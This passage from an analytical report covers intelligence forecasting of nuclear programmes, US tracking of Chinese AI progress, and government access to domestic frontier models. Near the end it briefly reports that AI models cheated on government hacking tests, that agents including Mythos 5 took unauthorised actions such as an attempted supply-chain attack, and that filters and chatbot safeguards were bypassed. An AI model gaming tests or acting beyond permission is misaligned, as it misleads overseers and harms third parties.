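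Miller found that U.S. intelligence agencies were no better at judging the nuclear intentions of U.S. allies, or of democracies, than those of other countries.

### Does more information help?

Some theories of international relations hold that the more a state spends on intelligence, the less often it is wrong. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* tests this by comparing how three governments assessed the nuclear programs of India and Argentina. The United States collected the most intelligence, Britain came second and West Germany was far behind. India was a democracy that made little effort to hide its facilities, while Argentina was under military rule for much of the period and built its uranium plant in secret.

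More information helped analysts describe what a country already had. The United States, with the widest collection, came closest to detecting the Argentine plant. But more reports about a government's intentions did not reliably make those intentions clearer. The Americans and the British had large resources but produced disappointing estimates on India. Bollfrass could not see exactly which reports the analysts had, so he inferred their information from each service's reach. His sample was also small, with only two countries.

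Analysts also interpret new information through theories they already hold. American and British analysts expected India to build a bomb mainly in response to China or Pakistan. This helped lead them to overestimate the chance of an Indian bomb in the 1960s, when China tested its first weapons. It then led them to underestimate that chance in the early 1970s, because they saw no new threat large enough to push India into the test it went on to conduct.

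Extra reports can even make a judgement worse if analysts treat them as independent when they are not. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that a country has a secret programme, and each new report is twice as likely to appear if the programme exists as if it doesn't. Five independent reports multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32, and raise the probability to 89%. If all five repeat one informant's story, the odds should only double, which raises the probability to 33%. American agencies made a similar mistake over Iraq's supposed mobile germ factories, where nearly all the evidence came from one man.

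An intelligence service may also fail to use information its government already has. After India's test, an American post-mortem found that analysts had given "scant attention" to the few reports that hinted at Indian intentions. Collectors had mostly assumed that somebody else was responsible for finding hard evidence. In 1970 British intelligence had trouble getting relevant information about India from the Foreign Office.

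### One chief or many offices?

Putting one person in charge might keep agencies from losing reports between offices. Vince Houghton makes this argument in *The Nuclear Spies*, where he says the United States assessed Germany's wartime nuclear programme correctly but failed to foresee the Soviet bomb because it centralised the first intelligence effort and not the second.

Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, took over atomic intelligence in September 1943, with the authority to recruit scientists and make military units cooperate. His Alsos Mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, followed the Allied armies into Europe to find German physicists and their papers. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg that convinced its members that Germany would not get a bomb. After the war the government dismantled this system, and the new CIA had little power over the military's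 intelligence services.

In *Book Review Roundtable*, Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues were not persuaded that centralisation made the difference. Timothy McDonnell pointed out that the Americans became confident about Germany only after an invasion allowed the Alsos Mission to reach its scientists and laboratories. No such mission could enter the Soviet Union, so a centralised service might have learned just as little there.

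Joshua Rovner added that the Americans made mistakes in the German case. Groves and his colleagues dismissed early signs that Germany had no serious programme. When German physicists published work on subjects that the United States censored, the Americans suspected a trick. British codebreakers read thousands of German messages and found no sign of a bomb, but the Americans gave this too little weight because they could not see the source. Rovner suggests that a team created to look for a German bomb may have found it hard to conclude that there wasn't one. The mistake did little harm, since the Allies were going to defeat Germany anyway.

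A single chief can also spread his own errors. Groves was badly wrong about the Soviet bomb, and Rovner argues that a powerful intelligence chief might have made the official view harder to change. Central control would have helped only if better estimates were scattered around the agencies, and Houghton's own evidence suggests that they were not. Several American scientists and diplomats outside the agencies predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949, but officials ignored them, partly because of their support for international control of atomic energy. Both Rovner and Nancy Gallagher think that excluding these scientists did more damage than the lack of a central office.

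Houghton's argument fits Dimona better than either of his own cases, because the clues existed and were spread across different offices. But the offices could have shared those clues without a single commander, and nobody has tested whether a chief like Groves would have drawn the right conclusion.

### Techniques for analysts

Reformers have also tried to improve how analysts think. The former CIA officer Richards Heuer designed a well-known technique, the analysis of competing hypotheses, to stop analysts from gathering support for a favourite answer. An analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a grid and the evidence down the side, marks whether each piece of evidence fits or contradicts each explanation, and prefers the explanation with the fewest contradictions.

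Intelligence organisations recommended the technique for years without rigorous tests. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), by Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami, tested it with about fifty analysts from the same cohort. The researchers trained half of them in the technique and asked them to use it on a probability problem, while the others worked however they liked. The problem used invented facts, so the researchers could calculate the correct probabilities and measure how far each analyst's estimates were from them.

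The trained analysts were better at recognising which information was useful, but their probabilities were slightly less accurate than the untrained group's and less likely to add up as they should. Both groups made large errors.

Simple arithmetic worked much better. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaged the answers of several analysts. Together, the two steps cut the average error by 61%. The invented numbers below show why this helps when exactly one of four possibilities is true.

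| | A | B | C | D | Total | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 45% | 30% | 15% | 10% | 100% | |
| First analyst | 60% | 40% | 30% | 10% | 140% | 10 points |
| Second analyst | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 80% | 5 points |
| First analyst, adjusted | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% | 100% | 5 points |
| Second analyst, adjusted | 35% | 35% | 15% | 15% | 100% | 5 points |
| Average of the adjusted answers | 42.5% | 32.5% | 17.5% | 7.5% | 100% | 2.5 points |

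The adjustment takes 10 points off each of the first analyst's answers and adds 5 to each of the second's. This removes an error that must exist, since the four probabilities should add up to 100%, not 140% or 80%. Averaging then cancels some of the errors that the analysts don't share, but it can't remove an error that they all make. If every analyst in 1949 believed that the Soviet Union was short of uranium, averaging their forecasts would have produced a confident wrong answer.

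This was one experiment on a well-defined problem, and the trained analysts had only just learned the technique. Experienced users might do better with it, especially on open-ended questions where listing the alternatives is much of the work. But the technique depends on how analysts mark the evidence. In 2002, an analyst who attributed the failure to find Iraqi weapons to successful hiding could have marked it as consistent with an arsenal, and filling in the grid would not have exposed the error. The evidence for averaging is stronger because combining many people's forecasts also produced large gains in the volunteers' forecasting tournament.

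### How strong is the evidence?

| Condition | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts review past errors | American judgements of nuclear intentions improved sharply by 1960, but agencies overcorrected on India and Iraq | Moderate |
| Inspectors have regular access | Estimates were better where inspections were stricter, but Iraq and Israel hid major work from inspectors or visitors | Moderate for declared sites, weak for hidden ones |
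| The agency collects more information | It helped describe facilities in India and Argentina, but did not reliably clarify intentions | Moderate for capability, weak for intentions |
| Offices share what they have | Post-mortems on Israel and India found that agencies had lost or neglected useful reports | Moderate, though both reviews began with a failure |
| One chief controls the work | The German success depended on an invasion | Weak |
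| Outside scientists are heard | Some of them were right about the Soviet bomb when officials were wrong | Suggestive, from one case |
| Analysts use competing hypotheses | One experiment found no gain in accuracy | Weak evidence against |
| Someone corrects and averages probabilities | One experiment with analysts and a large forecasting tournament found substantial gains | Strong for short-range questions, untested for new technologies |

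## How well do US agencies track AI in China?

Chinese AI companies publish far more about their work than any Cold War weapons programme did. They describe their methods in papers, and many let anyone download their best models. American agencies start with better evidence than they had on Soviet missiles or Israel's reactor at Dimona, yet DeepSeek still surprised Washington in January 2025.

### The DeepSeek surprise

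DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, released a language model called V3 in December 2024. In January it released R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 beat OpenAI's reasoning model o1 on several measures. DeepSeek also claimed to have spent only $6 million on training, though that figure left out its earlier experiments. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

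The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, an opinion article, lists public signs that analysts could have noticed. From 2023, Chinese media ran admiring profiles of DeepSeek that described its ambition to build human-level AI and its large new office. Hangzhou was offering AI developers up to 250 million yuan a year (about $34 million) towards their computing costs. The American research firm SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek's capabilities several times.

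Some of these signs look stronger in hindsight than they were. Many Chinese start-ups had big ambitions and new offices, so a profile of DeepSeek would not have set it apart. Its products were better evidence. Its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and in November DeepSeek put a preview of R1 online. Anyone who tried the preview could see that a Chinese company was only months behind OpenAI in this kind of reasoning.

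The article also says that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot by autumn 2024, but this seems to misstate a Bloomberg report. *Pentagon Employees Connected To Chinese DeepSeek Servers For Days Before Block* (2025), a repost of that report, says that military personnel began downloading DeepSeek code that autumn and that security teams saw no cause for concern. The Star's *Pentagon workers used DeepSeek’s chatbot for days before block* (2025) says that staff used the chatbot itself in late January, for at least two days before the Pentagon moved to block it. Some people in the Defense Department therefore knew of DeepSeek before the shock, but trying out its code doesn't show that they warned the government about the company.

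Senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised by what DeepSeek had achieved. The Cipher Brief infers that the agencies had not warned them. That is plausible, but what the agencies knew is classified, and there may have been a warning in a report the officials had not read. Many leading American AI developers were surprised too, although they had the expertise to judge DeepSeek's work and a commercial reason to follow it.

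### How many chips could Huawei make?

Companies train and run AI models on thousands of specialised chips. The United States restricts sales of the best ones to China, so it matters how many China can make itself. On 12 June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who runs US export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend chips that year. Outsiders could check this figure, which Bloomberg Law reported in *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Kessler also warned against a "false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

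Independent estimates were higher. That September, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its best chip, the 910C, in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, not counting older models. SemiAnalysis put the 2025 total for all Ascend chips at around 800,000. Huawei does not publish its output, so these are estimates too.

The estimates probably differ mainly because of stockpiles. Kessler spoke of production capacity, while SemiAnalysis included chips that Huawei could assemble from parts it already had. These parts included processors made by Taiwan's TSMC, apparently for a front company, and foreign memory bought before the United States banned its sale to China in December 2024. The figures also depend on whether processors or finished chips are counted, because each 910C contains two processors.

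Kessler may have been right about what Chinese factories could make but still have given Congress too low a figure for what Chinese AI companies would receive. Huawei still depends on foreign parts. 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16% of Huawei's 2026 AI chips use Chinese-made memory, and that the rest rely on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. The low figure also suited Kessler, since it suggested that the controls he ran were working. But Huawei's output was small even by the higher estimates, as he had said. The United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China.

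### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

A trained AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights. If a developer publishes them, anyone with enough chips can run the model. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, downloads the weights of Chinese models and runs the models on its own cloud servers, so it does not have to rely on developers' claims about what the models can do.

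CAISI first tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and found them behind American ones in performance, cost and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In its later test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) converted such results into a gap in months. It gave the models problems in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, then used a statistical method from school testing to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty together. Under this method, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

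CAISI scored DeepSeek V4 at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison, at 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's published scale means ten times the odds of solving a task, so the 460-point gap means about 14 times the odds. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has an even chance of solving. To express the gap as time, CAISI looked for an American model about as capable as V4 and found GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

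The size of the gap depends heavily on the test.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024, a published mathematics contest | 96% | 96% |
| GPQA, published graduate-level science questions | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles that are not public | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test | 78% | 44% |

V4 looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. Published tests can make a model look better than it is, because its training data may include the questions and because an easy test can't distinguish between two strong models. CAISI fixed its list of tests before it saw the results, which kept it from picking tests that made Chinese models look bad.

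CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows a smaller gap. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released this model in June 2026. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as an American model from about six months earlier, and about as good at cyberattacks as one from about four months earlier.

CAISI has described its test results more cautiously than some politicians have. In MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that the first evaluation showed DeepSeek "trailing far behind". CAISI had stressed that its results were preliminary.

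### How far behind is China?

The best-known outside measure comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. By its count, American companies have built every leading model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

Officials' estimates have usually been close to this. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was three to six months behind, and the White House later said he meant models, not chips. The strongest Chinese model Epoch lists from that spring, an updated R1 from late May, scored almost the same as an OpenAI model released four months earlier, which supports his estimate. A year later, after leaving his post, Sacks put the US lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

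The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a different measure, from Bloomberg Intelligence, in which the gap in test performance shrank from 9% to 6% between May and June 2026. A small percentage gap can be consistent with a lag of several months, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. In CAISI's results, for example, DeepSeek V4 matched GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contest but trailed the American frontier by eight months overall.

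A second surprise came on 16 July 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the newest American models in one ranking of web-design coding. Until then, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that the US led by six to twelve months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

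A week after the release, the British and American testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In one test, the model had to build attacks on 41 known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, it got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which no earlier Chinese model was known to have done.

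The institutes could run only a few tests, all of cyber skills, so their results did not refute Fedasiuk. The newest American models soon reopened the gap. In late November the analysis firm Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and the best Chinese model, an updated Kimi, at 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The firm had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models. The same article cites an Epoch comparison that puts Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5.

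| When | Who | Estimated Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Sacks | 3–6 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI, on DeepSeek V4 | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | Sacks | 6–9 months |
| July 2026 | Fedasiuk | none, or nearly none |
| November 2026 | Epoch AI, on GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Government testers and outside trackers have been about equally accurate on released models because both can run them. CAISI has the advantage of unpublished tests, while Epoch has a consistent record going back to 2023. That record should have made Kimi K3 less surprising, since the gap between US and Chinese models has ranged from four to fourteen months and will sometimes be much smaller than average.

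The true lead may be somewhat longer than these figures because the trackers count from release dates. American companies often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months for this, which is the writer's personal estimate and would make the current lead eight or nine months.

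### The 2030 goal

The intelligence agencies' main public judgement on Chinese AI appears in the Annual Threat Assessment, which the National Intelligence Council prepares with the other agencies. The March 2026 edition was the first with a section on technology, according to BISI's *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*. The edition calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI and judges that Beijing wants to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030.

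The judgement about China's aim is almost certainly right, but it is little evidence of the agencies' skill, because the Chinese government announced its 2030 goal in a plan it published in 2017. The 2025 assessment had already made the same point, as Dawn's *China poses top military, cyber threat to US* reported. The judgement covers what China wants and not how likely it is to succeed, so nobody will be able to score it even in 2030.

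The alarms over Soviet cybernetics and Japan's Fifth Generation also began with a published ambition. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told Congress a month later, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (2026), that China's ambitions exceeded its abilities. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research group GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people across the American debate mistake Beijing's policy documents for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

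### What leaves a trace

Open-weight models give US agencies the clearest evidence of Chinese AI progress, because analysts can examine the models directly. Successive releases also provide a history of a company's work. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, for example, traces Z.ai's models back to a first public release in March 2021. But open-weight models show only finished work that a company has chosen to release. If Chinese companies stopped publishing weights, CAISI would lose its best source.

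Papers add detail about how a company built its model. DeepSeek's papers are informative enough that Epoch AI marks its estimate of the computing power used to train R1 as "Confident", while it lists the figure as unknown for most models from DeepSeek's American rivals, Anthropic and Google.

Legal chip imports are recorded in licences, customs records and company accounts. According to Legis1, Kessler gave the first official confirmation at a July 2026 hearing that Nvidia had begun shipping its powerful H200 chips to China. Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that year, of a type that falls just under the legal limit. But they get much of their computing power by renting chips abroad, mostly in Malaysia and Singapore. Customs data can show chips arriving in Malaysia, but not whose models they train. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew there with suitcases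 full of hard drives, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months.

Smuggled chips are even harder to count, because the known cases are smuggling attempts that failed. Kessler told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026) that his agents had helped to bring charges over a multi-billion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia. He had 25 enforcement officials stationed overseas and wanted 65, and said that his staff had more leads than they could follow. The number of known cases therefore depends partly on how many people are looking, and gives only a minimum for the amount of smuggling.

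Satellite images of a data centre show its cooling equipment and power lines, and the site's electricity supply roughly limits how many chips it can run. If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 100 megawatts can run about 70,000 of them. But less efficient Chinese chips would do less work with the same power, and the building could be used either to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. National electricity figures are even less useful to analysts. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and Qian points out that China's real shortage is of advanced chips and memory.

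Unreleased models may leave no outward sign. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that this could make the real gap between US and Chinese AI smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. Companies tend to release models quickly, which makes a large hidden lead unlikely, but this would not apply to a model built for the army.

A new algorithm can be known to only a few researchers, and outsiders may notice only that a company's models are better than its chips should allow. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, tried to explain such a discrepancy. The top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by past trends should put them 13 months ahead. The institute estimates that distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, reduces that lead by about 6.5 months.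 The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch measures.

The figures add up, but there is little evidence on distillation, and better algorithms could explain part of the recovery. American companies hold most of the evidence that could distinguish the two explanations, because they can see who is querying their models. Anthropic says its model Claude exchanged more than 151 million messages with Alibaba in three months.

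### Would more intelligence help?

An article in The Cipher Brief argues for reform because the agencies still devote most of their effort to traditional threats, although companies now drive the technologies that matter. It proposes a stronger centre for techno-economic intelligence, meaning intelligence on foreign industries and technologies, and an annual public report on which technologies will matter. It also proposes that the CIA and other agencies collect more on Chinese companies, and that analysts be able to talk to American companies more freely. Analysts must now clear bureaucratic hurdles first, because the agencies treat such conversations as a form of intelligence collection.

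The opposing argument is that the public evidence was good enough but people did not use it. SemiAnalysis followed DeepSeek, and Epoch measures the gap between American and Chinese models, both without secret sources. Qian notes that tests have repeatedly shown Chinese models behind, yet Americans keep saying China is about to win. She thinks the cause is anxiety about losing a race, which more intelligence would not relieve and might worsen.

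Closer contact with industry also has a drawback, because companies have an interest in what the government believes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" and that the US should respond by selling it more Nvidia chips. American AI companies can use the fear of China catching up to argue against regulation. Analysts would have to treat executives' claims as cautiously as those of any other source.

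The sceptics have the better argument about released models and published methods. Spending more on spies would have done little to prevent the DeepSeek surprise, but a few analysts who read Chinese and tested each new model could have warned of it. The reformers have the stronger case on rented and smuggled chips, because few public records cover them and the Huawei figure shows how much a hidden stockpile can matter. They also have a point about industry contact, because no government agency can see a distillation campaign as clearly as the company whose model is being copied.

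Military use is the strongest reason for secret collection. Armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so The Cipher Brief calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless on the battlefield. The military effect depends on which models the Chinese army has connected to its weapons and command systems, and no public test measures that.

The agencies could easily test whether their classified information helps them predict China's progress in AI. New Chinese models appear every few months, and CAISI's scores give a clear outcome to forecast for each. Before the next DeepSeek or Z.ai model is released, analysts with classified access and outside forecasters could each predict its score, and the agencies could then compare the two groups' errors.

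## How do governments learn what their own AI companies have built?

CAISI can usually download a Chinese model to test it. But the strongest models are American, and their developers keep the weights secret, so CAISI needs the developers' permission to test them.

Intelligence agencies are poorly placed to track their own country's AI companies, because they mostly watch foreign countries. But a government can get direct access to a domestic company much more easily than to a foreign one. It can legally require the company to report on its work, or negotiate pre-release access, which lets officials test a model before the public can use it. It can also read what the company publishes or buy its products.

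Officials often had to find out whether a foreign weapons programme existed, whereas it is public knowledge that OpenAI and Anthropic are building AI. It is harder to learn what a company's next model can do, whether its safeguards work, who already has it and what has gone wrong inside the company.

### From a duty to an offer

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required AI developers to report to the government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. A company training a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the weights and the results of its own safety tests. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion operations a second, would take almost four months to reach that threshold.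 The threshold measured computation, which is only a rough guide to a model's abilities, and officials depended on the company's own test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, from the law firm Linklaters, describes the revocation as a sign of his lighter touch on AI.

Testing by agreement survived. In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By the end of that year it and AISI, its British counterpart, had jointly tested a model from each company before release. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that CAISI's position became much less secure in 2026. In April the White House asked CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign days after he started.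 In May CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company, and White House officials had the announcement removed. In June they told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt did not last for Chinese models, since CAISI and AISI published their joint test of Kimi K3 in July.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the security agencies the leading role. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) requires them to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The partners may get a model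 well before the public does, although news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release.

An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order also rules out any mandatory licence. This was a limited concession because, as the legal site Just Security pointed out, the president could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

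The order covers a model only if it is good at hacking. A model would not be covered just because it could help someone make a dangerous biological virus or had deceived its own developer.

### How Washington lost track of a model, then cut it off

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it publicly. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to more than 40 organisations so that they could repair their own systems. The NSA was using the model, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), although the Pentagon, its parent department, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off as a security risk. CAISI was reportedly testing it as well. Axios found that CISA, which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, did not have the model. CISA had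 also lost more than a third of its staff.

The government then lost track of who else had Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, but Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more had received access. Two White House officials said the company took days to name them, and that one was a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of ties to China. Someone close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name. Both accounts come from anonymous sources in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a *Washington Post* story carried by The Spokesman-Review.

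On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its newest Mythos model with filters that block dangerous requests. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and also a competitor, found a way past the filters and told the administration. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems in hours*. It could not check its customers' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. The NSA lost access to Mythos during the dispute, according to a *New York Times* report cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's Mythos finds vulnerabilities in classified US govt systems* (2026). Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* dates the models' return to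 1 July.

Amazon's report seems to have been accurate, but officials may have misjudged how much the flaw mattered. Older Claude models and free Chinese ones could already do what Amazon had described, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. Anthropic called the flaw narrow, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed. More than 100 security specialists wrote to the government that the Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to *Anthropic's Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, an Associated Press story in SecurityWeek. Some signatories worked for companies that wanted the models back. A civilian testing body that routinely compared each new model with older ones could have told the White House in a day or two whether Fable 5 could do anything they couldn't.

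On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it was giving its new GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. It said this should not become the long-term default, RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both said the order had set up a licensing system in all but name. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the series of individual interventions a "shadow AI policy".

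In late September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary accord under which the industry would in effect police itself. On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by his intelligence director, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the head of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton now also leads discussions of domestic technology policy (DiMolfetta, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*, 2026), so the official who oversees foreign intelligence has a large part in deciding what Washington asks of American companies.

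### Duties in California and the EU

Washington relied on voluntary cooperation, but California and New York have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a federal draft would override some state laws. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and it covers American companies that sell their models in Europe.

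| Rule | Who has to comply | What the government learns | Can officials test the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023–25 | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations | Training, security and the company's own test results | The reporting duty gave them no right to |
| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | What the company offers | Yes, if the company agrees |
| California | Developers using more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for those earning over $500 million a year | Serious safety incidents within 15 days, and summaries of the risks from models used in-house | No |
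| EU | Developers whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | That the model exists, documents on request, and serious incidents | Yes, the European Commission may do so |

The EU's rules are the only ones now in force that give officials a legal right to test a private company's model, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's rules extend further, to models that the public can't use. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore have reporting duties to the EU and California that they don't have to the US federal government.

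These duties still leave large gaps. California requires companies to report a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury, and it sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An AI agent that broke into a government database and hurt nobody would probably not meet either standard.

### What the British testers found

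AISI provides the best public record of what access can reveal. It had studied more than 30 advanced AI systems by the end of 2025. It too relies on voluntary agreements with companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

To measure hacking skill, AISI builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and lets a model try to take one over. One range requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take human experts about 20 hours. AISI reported that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. An attacker can try again after failing, and at 30% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

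AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December it announced that two OpenAI models had broken into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 attempts that ran to the end. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The models had only a goal and worked out the methods themselves, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

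AISI's forecasts had underestimated how quickly AI models would improve. It had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. It also estimates a "time horizon", the length of hacking tasks, in human working time, that the best models can reliably complete. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes how that estimate changed.

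| Forecast or estimate | What followed |
|---|---|
| November 2025: the time horizon doubles every 8 months, or almost threefold a year | In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold a year |
| February 2026: doubling every 4.7 months | Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 beat the trend that spring |
| No model released in 2026 will solve Zero Energy | Two models had solved it by 1 December |

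AISI could measure existing models well because it had access to them, but it could not tell from this how good the next ones would be. Even the developers may not know that until training ends.

The December result also comes with caveats. AISI tested the models with their safeguards off, on a small network with no cloud services, no security staff watching for intruders, and some standard Windows protections turned off. A setup error gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to reach by breaking in, though they still had no login details. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the next version will test starting points both inside and outside the network.

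AISI thinks the Astra models can probably do more than it observed in the test. Earlier in 2026, it found that models score higher when testers let them use more computing power, so any test with a spending cap can miss abilities that an attacker with a larger budget would find. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but did not take it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

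High scores can mislead as well. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all its tests of hacking skill, so staff have to check how a model reached its answer as well as whether it did. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. During a routine AISI test that summer, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI disclosed the incident, tightened its security and investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others will install).

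Governments can answer some questions without special access. In November the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on four publicly available chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Their safeguards failed to stop GAO investigators from developing detailed plans for attacks, according to *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026).

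### Two public warnings

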